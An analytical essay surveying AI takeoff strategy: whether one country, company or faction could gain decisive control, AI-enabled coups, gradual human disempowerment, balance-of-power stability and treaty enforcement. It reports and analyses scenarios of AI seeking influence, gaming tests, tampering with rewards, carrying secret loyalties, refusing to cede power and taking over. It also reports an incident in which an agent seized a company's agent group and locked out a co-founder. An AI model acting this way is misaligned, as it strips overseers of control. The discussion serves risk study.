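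A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* objects that leaks, spying and the ordinary spread of technology happen at a human pace. The commenter also expects the side further into an intelligence explosion to become much harder to hack. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

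The objection is stronger for some kinds of copying than for others. Hiring away an engineer will take about as long as it does now, even if the engineer's knowledge goes out of date much faster. Distillation is mostly machine work, so it could speed up nearly as much as research does, but the leader can stop it by not selling its best model. If leading companies come to rely on models that nobody outside can use, there is much less reason to expect rivals to keep up.

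### Who is ahead in late 2026

The top released models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly level on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks in November 2026. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Models with published weights trail by less. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that they were four months behind the best closed models on average, a gap of 8 points, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated the lag at three months and 7 points.

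If copying had sped up along with research, the lag in months should have shrunk as progress accelerated, but it grew slightly. This is only weak evidence, because the two averages cover different periods and differ by just one month, and developers of open models also do plenty of original work. Still, there is no sign yet of followers catching up fast enough to offset a leader's faster progress.

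A single release can make the gap look smaller than the averages do. Moonshot announced its open model Kimi K3 in July 2026. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). These counts deserve less weight than Epoch AI's index because a developer can choose tests that suit its own model.

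Neither kind of comparison includes unreleased models. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Companies use their internal models to build the next ones, so a lead in internal models matters most for a takeoff. Outsiders can't measure that lead, which could be months even between companies whose released models perform equally well.

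### From better AI to command of the world

A leader with an eightfold advantage still has to turn it into power over everyone else. J. Storrs Hall doubted that this was feasible, and Tomasik found his argument one of the more convincing against a hard takeoff. Hall argued that an AI trying to become a world power by improving itself would have to outpace the whole world economy, which at the time included 7 billion people and all their natural resources and machinery. The AI would do better to specialise, sell its services and buy what it needs. Tomasik compares this to power-hungry people, who usually go to Wall Street or Silicon Valley and rarely plot world domination in a basement.

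Tomasik considered two reasons why an AI might behave differently. He doubted that it would think of a strategy no human has, but he took more seriously the possibility that it would spread copies of itself over the Internet. The easiest way to spread, though, is to become a product that many people want to install, much as Hall said. Once it was everywhere, the AI might hack into control systems or quietly suppress competing AI projects. Tomasik found this scenario more plausible than rapid self-improvement, and it would need only human-level intelligence.

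Bostrom's case for a decisive strategic advantage relies less on outproducing everyone than on timing. He argued that a fast takeoff would probably be over before a second project could begin its own, so the first project would briefly have no equal and could use that time to stop the others. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, call today's version of this view the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect that once AI does AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. They then expect the leader to develop ways to remove its rivals' ability to retaliate, such as cyberattacks that disable nuclear forces, defences against nuclear missiles or huge coordinated drone swarms. If disarming its rivals took few resources, the leader could do it before its output matched the rest of the world's.

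Both steps are open to challenge. A gap can only grow if each side's progress depends on its own AI alone, and every form of copying weakens that condition. An attacker would also need to be nearly certain of success before trying to disarm a nuclear power, because a handful of surviving warheads could destroy the attacker's cities. The historical evidence is mixed. A faction can become extremely dangerous without starting with a large share of the world's resources. Adolf Hitler controlled a negligible share in 1920 and had conquered much of Europe two decades later, but a coalition with far greater resources then defeated him.

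Even a faction able to dominate might choose not to. Tomasik points out that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not use them to destroy the Soviet Union. He adds that AI would allow far more sophisticated surveillance and control than anyone had in the 1940s, so a country with a monopoly on superintelligence might keep that monopoly without attacking anyone.

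### Outgrowing everyone else

A country could also become dominant just by getting richer. Large and small economies now grow at broadly similar rates, so their relative sizes change slowly. Forethought argues that advanced AI could change this, because a country could spend its output on making more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to reinvest. Growth would then speed up as an economy got bigger, so larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones.

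A simple version of this has output follow

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. Take two blocs that don't trade with each other, one with 60 per cent of world output and the other with 40, and set k so that the formula gives the larger bloc infinite output after 30 years. (Physical limits would stop the growth before then.) The larger bloc has 67 per cent of world output after 15 years, 86 per cent after 27 and 98 per cent a few months before year 30.

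Forethought considers several objections to the idea that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world. If everyone else trades freely with each other, they behave like one large economy, so the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter, though with its allies it already has more than half. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a comparable rise would take the US to about 70 per cent. No country can make everything it needs, and cutting off trade might reduce output to a third of its previous level for a while, but a government might accept that if its economy would soon double every year or faster. Members of a winning bloc might also fear that some of them would later outgrow the others, though a shared ideology or binding commitments could reassure them.

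Forethought finds one objection to a lead becoming control most convincing, which is that rivals would copy the leader's technology. Preventing this would take a large, coordinated effort that the leader's own companies would oppose, and in a democracy the public probably would too. Forethought thinks a US-led bloc might make that effort to stay ahead of authoritarian countries, or a small group might after seizing power at home. Resources in space could also make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system's resources while it was ahead would stay ahead even after its rivals copied its technology.

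Forethought describes how a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. In its example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion worth of robots and factories that can build more of themselves. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company's robots and factories doubled every month, they would be worth $512 trillion in nine months. If they doubled every year, this would take nine years, and a competitor or the government would almost certainly step in first. The essay first estimated a doubling time of about a year, but a later note calls faster growth more plausible after an explosion in software. The essay still considers the outcome unlikely.

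Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, models when a head start fades and when it feeds itself. Let x be the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and z its advantage in how widely it uses AI, both on a logarithmic scale. If chips are plentiful, and once the initial head start is over,

dx/dt = ax + bz

dz/dt = cx + dz

The constants a and d describe how each gap affects its own growth, and each is negative if imitation closes that gap. The constant b measures how much a country learns from using AI widely, and c measures the extent to which better AI encourages wider use. The lead fades if a + d < 0 and ad > bc. Otherwise it normally grows.

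Suppose a and d are both −0.2, so that each gap would halve in about three and a half years if the other did not affect it. If b and c are 0.1, the lead fades, eventually halving about every seven years. If b and c are 0.3, the lead doubles about every seven years, even though imitation works as well as before. One actor can therefore become dominant without an intelligence explosion, which would be represented by a positive a because a lead in technology would then grow by itself. A shortage of chips can slow the leader down, but it can also protect the lead if the leader spends its extra income on new capacity faster than its rivals can.

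Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of three to 24 months. In about half, the leader became more than 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In about a fifth, the gap tended to close. In the rest it tended to widen, but slowly enough that after 20 years the leader was only about 30 per cent richer on average. The length of the head start affected how extreme the gap became but had almost no effect on whether it tended to close.

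These shares are weak evidence of how likely dominance is in reality, because they depend heavily on the range of values Sytsma allowed for a. The simulations drew it evenly between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five-eighths of them had a self-reinforcing lead built in. Nearly four in five of those reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about one in 18 of the others. Sytsma set the upper limit of 0.5 by assuming, for simplicity, that a quarter of the leader's gain in research speed would survive imitation, but how well rivals can copy the leader is the point in dispute.

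The simulations are more useful for comparing ways to stop a leader. Sytsma tested what happened if the follower restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and slowed its construction of new capacity once the leader was five times as rich. At medium strength, these measures prevented the 100-fold gap in 68 per cent of cases without an intelligence explosion but only 6 per cent of cases with one. The model leaves out war, alliances and loss of control over AI, all of which could matter more than trade restrictions by that stage.

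### Taking over a state from within

A small group could also gain control by using AI to seize power in its own country, without overtaking any foreign rival. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. The people most likely to attempt such a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and established democracies would be at risk too.

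The forum summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out that even a dictator today depends on soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government, and either group can refuse. An AI workforce could replace both groups and be loyal only to the person in charge. Forethought describes two further dangers. Someone might give an AI system secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so that it serves one faction while appearing to serve everyone. Or a few officials might have sole access to the most powerful systems and use them to plan, persuade and build weapons until they can take over.

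The secrecy that protects a lead over foreign rivals also makes this last danger worse, because fewer people know what the best systems can do. Davidson and his co-authors want AI projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best ones with several independent parties. They also want governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier. Amadori and colleagues report a similar worry about states that win an AI race. An engineer or hacker who had hidden an instruction in the winning system might overthrow the government almost at once, in what they call a "snap coup".

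People who stage such a coup may not keep the power they seize. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust the AI to take power for them and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had aims of its own, they would have made its takeover much easier.

### Rivals who see it coming

All these routes take time, and other states would probably notice at least some of them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage any rival that seemed about to gain sole control of superintelligence, first by cyberattack and if necessary by bombing its data centres. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If the threat is credible, no state tries to gain sole control, and power stays divided.

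*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* gives less reason for confidence that such threats would keep the peace. It assumes that no international agreement restrains the race and that access to AI decides almost everything else. Under these assumptions, the race ends in one of three ways: a winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, humanity loses control of the AI, or the states that are behind start a war between major powers. They attack if they can see that waiting will weaken their position, either because AI research has become predictable or because they can observe the leader's progress. Smaller countries can do little except ally themselves with a superpower and hope that it wins, keeps control of its AI and treats them well.

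The three endings follow largely from the assumptions. If rivals can copy quickly, falling behind is not fatal and they have less reason to attack first. States that can observe each other's research can also check whether an agreement is being kept, which can help prevent a war. A leader might try to avoid an attack by offering concessions while continuing its project in secret. Foreign inspectors visited the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme only about two years after a defector revealed it, and a project close to superintelligence might need only a few months to get there.

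Fear of losing an AI race could do damage even if no state is about to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make states unsure who is stronger and afraid of being overtaken, and would encourage them to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. It adds that a state with a decisive advantage could replace today's anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, with a hierarchy.

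Role-playing games give some idea of how rivals might react. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, in which participants play governments and technology companies racing towards transformative AI. Some sessions ended with several winners. Players also stole technology and broke agreements. The organisers often saw states that were behind start a conflict near the end to stop a rival from locking in its power and values, which undid careful safety work. Players generally portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, and the companies as more reckless than either.

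Players lose nothing when a simulated war goes badly, which probably makes them more willing to attack than real leaders would be. The game's designers also meant it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The sessions are better evidence that an actor with a lead may provoke an attack than of how often this would happen.

One forecast posted on an internet forum tries to put numbers on the outcomes. Its author gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project will aim for sole control and a one-third chance that it will aim for a balance of power. Projects of the first kind avoid catastrophe a quarter of the time, because they rush and neglect safety. Those of the second kind avoid it three-quarters of the time. The rest is multiplication:

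| Aim of the leading project | Chance it is tried | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if tried | Chance of that outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control by one nation | 2/3 | 1/4 | About 17% |
| Balance of power | 1/3 | 3/4 | 25% |

The remaining 58 per cent is the chance of catastrophe, meaning that humanity is destroyed or permanently loses power. All four inputs are personal judgements, and the results are sensitive to them. If racing projects avoided catastrophe half the time, the chance of control by one nation would rise to 33 per cent and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 42 per cent.

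The forecast's categories also differ from the usual ones. It classes a joint project of all the nuclear powers, with one superintelligence serving them all, as a balance of power, although by Bostrom's definition it could be a singleton. It classes an AI taking over and ruling alone as a catastrophe. On the forecaster's own figures, the chance that a single agency of some kind ends up in charge could therefore be far higher than 17 per cent.

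## How a world of many factions would work and whether it would last

If no project gets far enough ahead to dominate the rest, many companies and states will share power over AI. People could still lose control, because each faction has reasons to let AI make more of its decisions, and eventually nobody may be able to take back the power to make them.

### How power could pass to AI without a coup

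Suppose a firm lets AI choose its suppliers and negotiate prices, with a manager approving each deal. A competitor drops the approval step and closes deals in minutes instead of days, so the first firm has to do the same or lose business. An army faces a similar choice when enemy drones react faster than its officers can. Governments then need their own AI to keep track of automated firms and armies. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, and no AI seizes power along the way.

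*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this process could permanently disempower humanity. It says institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because economies and states need their work. Labour receives about 60 per cent of US output, a share that has hardly changed in over a century, and people spend what they earn on things they want. Even the cruellest regimes depended on human soldiers and workers, and tended to collapse if they failed to meet people's basic needs. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to care what its citizens think.

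Several other pressures also favour replacing people with AI. A company can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, without paying a minimum wage or social security contributions. Students and employers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, so the replacement happens sooner. Firms that profit from automation can use the money to lobby for more of it. Kulveit and his co-authors describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people get richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people can't afford necessities even though the economy looks rich by the usual measures.

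Tomasik had made a similar point by comparing uncontrolled AI to the world economy. The economy is more capable than any single person, and it improves itself, since better tools help people make better tools. It also moves roughly towards higher output, whether or not anyone wants that. He expected AI to gain power in much the same way, through trade and productivity. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected to calling groups of people superintelligent, because no number of ordinary eight-year-olds, however well organised, could beat a chess grandmaster. Tomasik replied that organisations do get smarter over time, as successful ones survive and others copy them. But his comparison can survive Alexander's objection even without this reply, because it only requires that a system can move in a direction nobody in it chose, as economies do.

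Delegation to AI agents is growing quickly from a low level. *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says organisations are rapidly deploying these agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. Zvi reports that commerce through such agents grew 80-fold in three months, though it is still too small to affect the wider economy. He also summarises an observational study of 2,000 Claude users, whose sense of their own capabilities dipped slightly over six months, especially among young adults. This is at most a hint of the dependence Kulveit and his co-authors fear, because Claude users are an unusual group and the study could not show that AI caused the dip.

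### Easy targets and hidden aims

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) explains how AI could go wrong in a world like this even while it meets its targets. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods. An AI can learn to persuade someone by trying many messages and seeing which ones work, but it can't learn to help them find the truth that way. As AI gets more powerful, the gap widens between how well it can pursue goals that are easy to measure and how well it can pursue those that aren't. Police forces might lower reported crime by suppressing complaints, and investors who want to improve the world might get advisers who only convince them that they have.

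People would notice some of this and choose better measures. Eventually, though, correcting the measures would become too complicated for them, and they would give that job to AI trained on other measures. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people might sincerely disagree about whether anything was wrong, since most of them would be getting richer.

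Christiano also worried about AI systems that want influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever performs well, and an AI that wants influence has good reason to perform well. Testing for good behaviour could make matters worse by favouring systems that are good at passing tests. These systems would do useful work until society depended on so much automation that it could not recover from many failures at once. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures. Or the change might be almost silent, with generals giving an order that is ignored and then having to rely on the same systems to respond.

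In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano compared this position to having hired 100 billion employees and delegated all the work to them. By then, if AI workers count as "people", almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose going back.

Something faintly like the ignored order has already happened at one company. Zvi quotes Sy Campos, who said that an agent running on GPT-6.2 Astra took over the company's internal group of agents, froze the lead agent and locked his co-founder out of his main means of directing them. It began when content filters stopped the lead agent from working. This looks more like a malfunction than a bid for power, and no one has reported serious harm. But the people nominally in charge lost control for a time, even though no one had planned it.

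Christiano thought these problems would be worse if progress was fast. With a fast enough takeoff, he expected much the same failures to happen inside one AI company before its systems spread through society.

### Competition that nobody directs

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a version in which no particular AI is to blame. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), software that recommends business decisions becomes good enough to replace managers, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with each other, forming what Critch calls the "production web". They sell people plentiful cheap goods, so regulators who judge companies by whether consumers benefit find nothing to object to. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies,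 and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or become unimportant. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, governments can't shut them down without fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. The companies eventually use up or destroy the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

Critch then changes the details. In one variant, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same, because competition to produce more cheaply fills any gap these changes leave. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up, and it may be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to dissuade one person. Likewise, making one company's AI safe might achieve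 little if the company still faced the same competitive pressure.

A multipolar outcome doesn't guarantee that people will have decades to react. In another variant of the story, automated organisations start by brokering deals in a new digital currency. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, and in the second year they are covering the Earth with self-copying factories.

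### What might keep people in charge

People can still own an automated company. If its AI does what the owners want, the company can compete as hard as any other and pay them the profits. Efficient production doesn't require it to spend that money destroying their water supply. In Critch's story, the disaster also depends on the companies having aims that came out of training and that nobody fully understands. Competition might still spread such AI faster than people can check it, but the danger then comes from competition and uncontrolled AI together.

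Some economists go further and expect law and property to protect people even from AI systems with quite different aims. Hanson has argued that such systems would need laws to deal peacefully with each other, and would hesitate to undermine those laws by robbing humans. People might need to keep only a small share of the economy, since 1 per cent of an economy 1,000 times as large as today's would be ten times today's total output.

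This is a serious argument for expecting people to stay comfortable, at least while their income rises faster than the price of land and energy. It is a weaker argument that they would stay in control. Governments have often confiscated one group's property while enforcing contracts for everyone else, so AI factions could keep the legal system they need but exclude people from it. Owning property also doesn't guarantee control, since Christiano's manipulated investors still own their shares in full. And property rights protect only those who have them, and most people and nearly all digital minds might not.

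The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that organisations will hand over so much. The median outcome they predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is that people and organisations will mostly stay in control, and that controlling AI will make up a growing part of people's jobs. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan separates inventing AI methods from the later stages of building products, early adoption and adapting to them. Tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful, and much of the delay between stages comes from that gap. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them.

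Naam's estimates for late 2026 give this view some support, since models that pass very demanding benchmarks still complete only short pieces of real work reliably without help. However, *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that gradual effects don't make a technology normal, and the disempowerment argument doesn't depend on AI spreading overnight. Slow adoption helps only if people use the extra time. A job supervising AI also doesn't necessarily give a person control over it. If a manager approves a thousand of an AI's decisions a day without understanding them, the AI is running the business.

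Another criticism is that people in these stories hardly fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that Kulveit and his co-authors describe feedback that speeds up disempowerment but leave out feedback that would slow it. People respond to what they believe is coming. For example, customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of AI could likewise produce mass movements and new laws before AI has done most of what people fear. Jedlička calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity". He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that people decide whether to go through the doors technology opens.

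Jedlička argues persuasively that society is unlikely to slide into disempowerment without a major fight, but he gives less reason to think that the resisters would win. Kulveit and his co-authors considered resistance, and they expected companies to use their growing wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that might restrain them. If people in one country refuse to cede control to AI while a rival country does so, they would face pressure to follow. Resistance would do the most good if it spread across borders early, while governments still needed human workers and soldiers.

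### Tomasik's invented century

Tomasik wrote a hypothetical history in which armies, rather than companies, drive the process. He meant it as a prompt for thinking about possible scenarios, not as a prediction.

Nearly every country has military drones by 2024, and by 2040 research on general AI has grown tenfold, with help from the major powers. In 2065 armies have robots with roughly the abilities of mammals, but the robots learn to tamper with their own reward signals. Engineers respond by giving AI systems goals about the outside world, and by building many systems of similar strength that watch each other and destroy any that disobey. From 2070 engineers bring up their AIs almost like children, teaching them political and moral beliefs and making them less able to learn new ones as they mature. An AI that has to read enemy propaganda does so in a read-only mode that keeps its beliefs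 from changing.

War breaks out between China and the United States in 2085. Robots fight each other at first and then begin to target people. China wins within days, and its defences against nuclear missiles deter the United States from launching any. The other countries join China's sphere the following year in return for concessions. The AIs running China's forces have learned to protect its supremacy, so they refuse to give up power. By 2100 events move too fast for people to take part, and the AIs keep them around out of something like respect for their parents. In 2125 the AIs work out how to stop their goals from changing. They all adopt the same goals and expand into space, with no concern for the animals and robots that suffer in the process.

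Tomasik himself criticised the story for leaving out other technologies, such as computer emulations of human brains, and for ignoring AI built for profit, which he thought might matter more than anything the armies did. He was suspicious of how closely the AIs' upbringing resembled that of human children. It would work only if progress was slow enough for engineers to correct their mistakes.

The story's biggest fault now seems to be that it leaves out companies, since private firms rather than armies built the leading systems, decades ahead of his schedule. His idea of raising AI on examples has held up better. Developers give models most of their knowledge of human values through vast amounts of human writing, then train them how to behave. The ending is also useful for thinking about stability. A war leaves one empire, and a separate technical advance makes the empire's goals permanent.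 Without that advance, the empire might eventually have split.

### Would a balance of power last?

Even in a gradual takeoff, Tomasik expected one decision-making agency to eventually take charge. A ruler with AI servants could reprogram them to want to obey, so once the ruler had enough power, only an outside attacker could take it away. He also thought a singleton would be more stable than competition, because competing factions keep changing in strength until one wins or they all agree to merge, and the competition doesn't come back after that.

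If a balance of power had a 1 per cent chance of ending in any given year, it would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five centuries. But if the annual risk halved every 50 years because factions got better at defending themselves, the balance would have about a 37 per cent chance of never ending. Tomasik's conclusion therefore requires that there be some risk of collapse every year and that this risk not shrink too fast.

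Whether it shrinks depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race between two powerful AIs, each trying to secure its position. The leader wins outright if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how much later the second AI starts, and the other two terms are how long each side needs to prepare and carry out its plan.

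| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 6 days | 3 days | One winner |
| 25 days | 30 days | 10 days | One winner |
| 15 days | 30 days | 10 days | Balance of power |
| None | 6 days | 10 days | One winner |

The model assumes that both AIs' takeoffs last equally long, so the length cancels out. It could still matter in reality if faster progress shortened attack times more than it shortened the lag. The model also favours the attacker by assuming that the leader attacks as soon as it can and that the two sides can't bargain. It covers only a single round, so it shows whether a balance of power would form, but readers can learn little from it about whether that balance would survive the next invention.

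The strongest argument that a balance would last is that defence improves and attackers have a lot to lose. Several countries have had nuclear weapons since the middle of the last century, and none has conquered the rest, though AI could weaken this deterrent. Factions could also divide up territory. In Critch's fast story, three automated organisations split the Earth and the space above it into sectors to avoid a war. That arrangement might last a very long time, but it leaves no room for people, so a stable balance among AI factions does not guarantee human control.

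Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more hopeful about people's prospects when there are many AIs. If each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a singleton would be safe one time in ten. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs would be on people's side, and people could form coalitions with them as small states do. With ten independent AIs, the chance of at least one ally is 65 per cent. But if the ten factions trained their systems in much the same way, their AIs might share the same flaw, and the chance could fall towards 10 per cent. One ally out of ten also might not be enough.

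A singleton may be less permanent than Tomasik suggested. Reprogramming servants works only if the ruler can tell what its changes do, and today's AI developers often can't tell what theirs do. An AI that copies itself across a galaxy would also have to keep its copies alike while messages between them took thousands of years to arrive. Tomasik conceded that a singleton formed by treaty might break down if its members still disagreed.

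### What a binding agreement needs

Factions could merge without a war if they agreed on common rules and a way to enforce them. In Tomasik's second fictional history, digital assistants learn their owners' goals so well that they run most of the world by 2110. Twenty years later, the countries they lead form a world government to avoid wars. He thought digital societies would find such agreements easier to keep because they would be more transparent. That may become true, but current AI models consist of huge numbers of learned parameters that even their makers can't interpret reliably.

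A treaty must make cheating unattractive. Suppose secretly breaking it would gain a faction G, while the others have a probability p of catching it before it gets too strong to punish. If they do catch it, it loses L, which includes whatever it was gaining from the treaty. A faction that cares only about its own advantage will comply if

p × L > (1 − p) × G

If G is 100 and L is 50, the others need a two in three chance of catching a cheat in time. If G, the prize, rises to 1,000, they need a 95 per cent chance. Superintelligence is about as large a prize as anyone can imagine, so inspectors would have to be very good and very quick, or the members would have to value the treaty highly for its own sake.

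The proposals of late 2026 fall well short of this. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, the prediction score on which its models improved steeply this year, as a measure for pacing AI development. Zvi reports that the company also called on others to publish their scores.

A shared score would help companies compare how fast each is progressing, but an agreement based on this one would miss a lot of progress. Most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from later stages of training and barely changed the score, so a limit on the score would have restrained very little of it.

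Inspectors inside the companies could learn more than they could from a single score. Zvi reports that OpenAI will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working within the company. METR's study of Anthropic shows that such access is valuable but has limits, because the public never saw most of the best evidence, and a competitor that can't see the evidence has to trust the inspector.

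Enforcement is the weakest part. If a company broke a voluntary agreement, the others could do little except criticise it and speed up themselves, which would end the agreement. Laws could impose real penalties. Zvi reports that *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, set out five things that AI legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had already taken alone. But an American law would not bind Chinese developers, and a company that slows down on its own gives its rivals time to catch up.

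### The argument over handing power to AI

The strongest reason for rivals to agree may be that they could all lose to their own AI. This risk gave practical importance to a dispute in November over what critics call "handoverism", the idea of deliberately giving superintelligent AI control of the future. According to Zvi, many people accused Anthropic of planning this, and Amodei replied at length. Zvi opposes a handover but thinks the company has no plan for what happens after superintelligence.

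Zvi also concedes the other side's main point, that once superintelligence exists, strong forces will push people to hand over power, and every known alternative looks worse to him in some way. For example, keeping humans in charge might mean giving enormous power to a few of them, or accepting that more automated rivals will win. He concludes that it would be reckless to keep trying to build superintelligence without a good plan for even a well-behaved one. Many others have said they oppose a handover too, and he praises a post OpenAI published on the subject.

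If all the leading companies want to avoid a handover, they could base an agreement on that shared interest. But gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to decide on a handover. A company could sincerely promise to keep people in control and then give up control one approval step at a time. To hold it to its promise, inspectors would need to measure how much control people still had, perhaps by testing whether staff could overrule an AI's decision or run the company for a week without the AI. Kulveit and his co-authors call for research on measuring disempowerment, and a treaty against handing over power would need such measurements.

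### Could AI systems police each other?

Heavily automated factions would probably need AI to enforce an agreement, because people would be too slow to monitor each other's systems. In Tomasik's military scenario, AIs of similar strength keep each other in line. He separately suggested building several AIs with different designs, so that an honest majority could expose any that turned treacherous. He doubted this would work, because it would be hard to keep the systems equally capable and developers might not pay for it.

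In *What failure looks like*, Christiano compares efforts to suppress influence-seeking AI to an immune system, which works only while it has some advantage in knowledge over what it is fighting. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, these efforts will have to rely largely on AI too, and the training that produced influence-seekers elsewhere could also produce them among the AIs meant to suppress them.

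Common standards can also erode without treachery. Critch gives the example of AI companies that compete by cutting back on safety, so that any company that keeps its standards falls behind. He adds that competition has sometimes raised standards and will probably affect industries differently. Much depends on whether customers or others reward careful companies, for example by refusing to buy from careless ones.

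## Suffering when one agent controls everything

Sotala and Gloor claim that a superintelligence that has become a singleton, an agent without rivals, could prevent almost any suffering outcome or cause one on the largest scale, depending on its values. It could outlaw torture everywhere and enforce the ban, or it could fill a galaxy with minds in agony, and nobody could stop it.

They think a superintelligence with humane values should try to become a singleton, so that it could prevent such outcomes. Whether a singleton would reduce suffering depends heavily on getting its values right. If a divided world would produce 1 unit of suffering, a humane singleton none and a bad singleton 10, a singleton has lower expected suffering only if its chance of being humane is above 90 per cent. If a bad singleton would produce only 2 units, any chance above 50 per cent is enough.

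Shulman expected happiness to outweigh suffering because some civilisations might devote resources to producing pleasure. A singleton without compassion would also undermine this reasoning, since it could prevent anyone from doing so.

### Workers and experiments

Writers often illustrate an indifferent AI with a *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have no wish to harm anyone, but it would need workers and scientific knowledge, and getting either could involve minds that suffer.

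The workers might be robots that build factories or programs that do research. Tomasik thinks that robots that navigate and avoid danger much as animals do could feel something like stress or fear when things went wrong. The AI might switch off a robot's fear before sending it into battle, but he suspects that an intelligent robot could still feel anguish at failing at its task.

An indifferent singleton would have little reason to spare its workers from suffering. Human empathy evolved partly because people raise children and depend on each other, and a singleton does neither. Sotala and Gloor add that the workers might suffer without enjoying much in return. They cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who suggested that negative emotions trigger specific reactions, such as fleeing in fear, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build up skills, friendships and resources.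 A singleton that wanted obedient workers might therefore have a use for their fear but no need for them to feel joy.

That argument relies on one theory of emotion, and workers that have to learn might need curiosity too. The philosopher David Pearce has argued that minds could be motivated by "gradients of bliss", always feeling good but steering towards whatever feels better. An indifferent AI would build such workers only if they did the job at least as well as the alternatives.

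The AI's experiments could cause even more suffering. To study psychology, it might create conscious simulated people, put them through all kinds of situations, and then delete them. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of minds inside a computer *mind crime*. The AI might also simulate the evolution of life many times to estimate how often intelligent aliens arise, repeating the hunger and predation of Earth's history each time.

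It is unclear whether such simulations would need to contain minds. Tomasik cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them step by step. If brains and ecosystems are like this, an AI would need large numbers of detailed simulations. Yet its simulations of whole planets would have to be coarse, and nobody knows how much detail it could omit before the simulated animals stopped feeling anything.

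Most of an indifferent AI's world might also be incapable of feeling, if its factories are as mechanical as Tomasik suspects. Running them might take only simple machines that interact in fixed ways, with few accidents and no hunger, predators or parasites. Molecular manufacturing might not need factories at all, and the finished paperclips would be inert. Tomasik still expects some intelligent supervisors, and at least a few planets' worth of computing power for science and defence.

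This probably makes the total much smaller, but still large. A billionth of one star's estimated capacity could still support 10^16 minds, as many as the animals farming would kill in about 140,000 years. The argument also fails for any AI whose goal itself requires complex computation, such as simulating lives that people would find worth living.

### Almost the right values

An AI can share many human values and still neglect most minds. If its makers taught it to care only about humans, or only about minds similar enough to human minds, it could treat its robots and simulated animals as a paperclip maximiser would.

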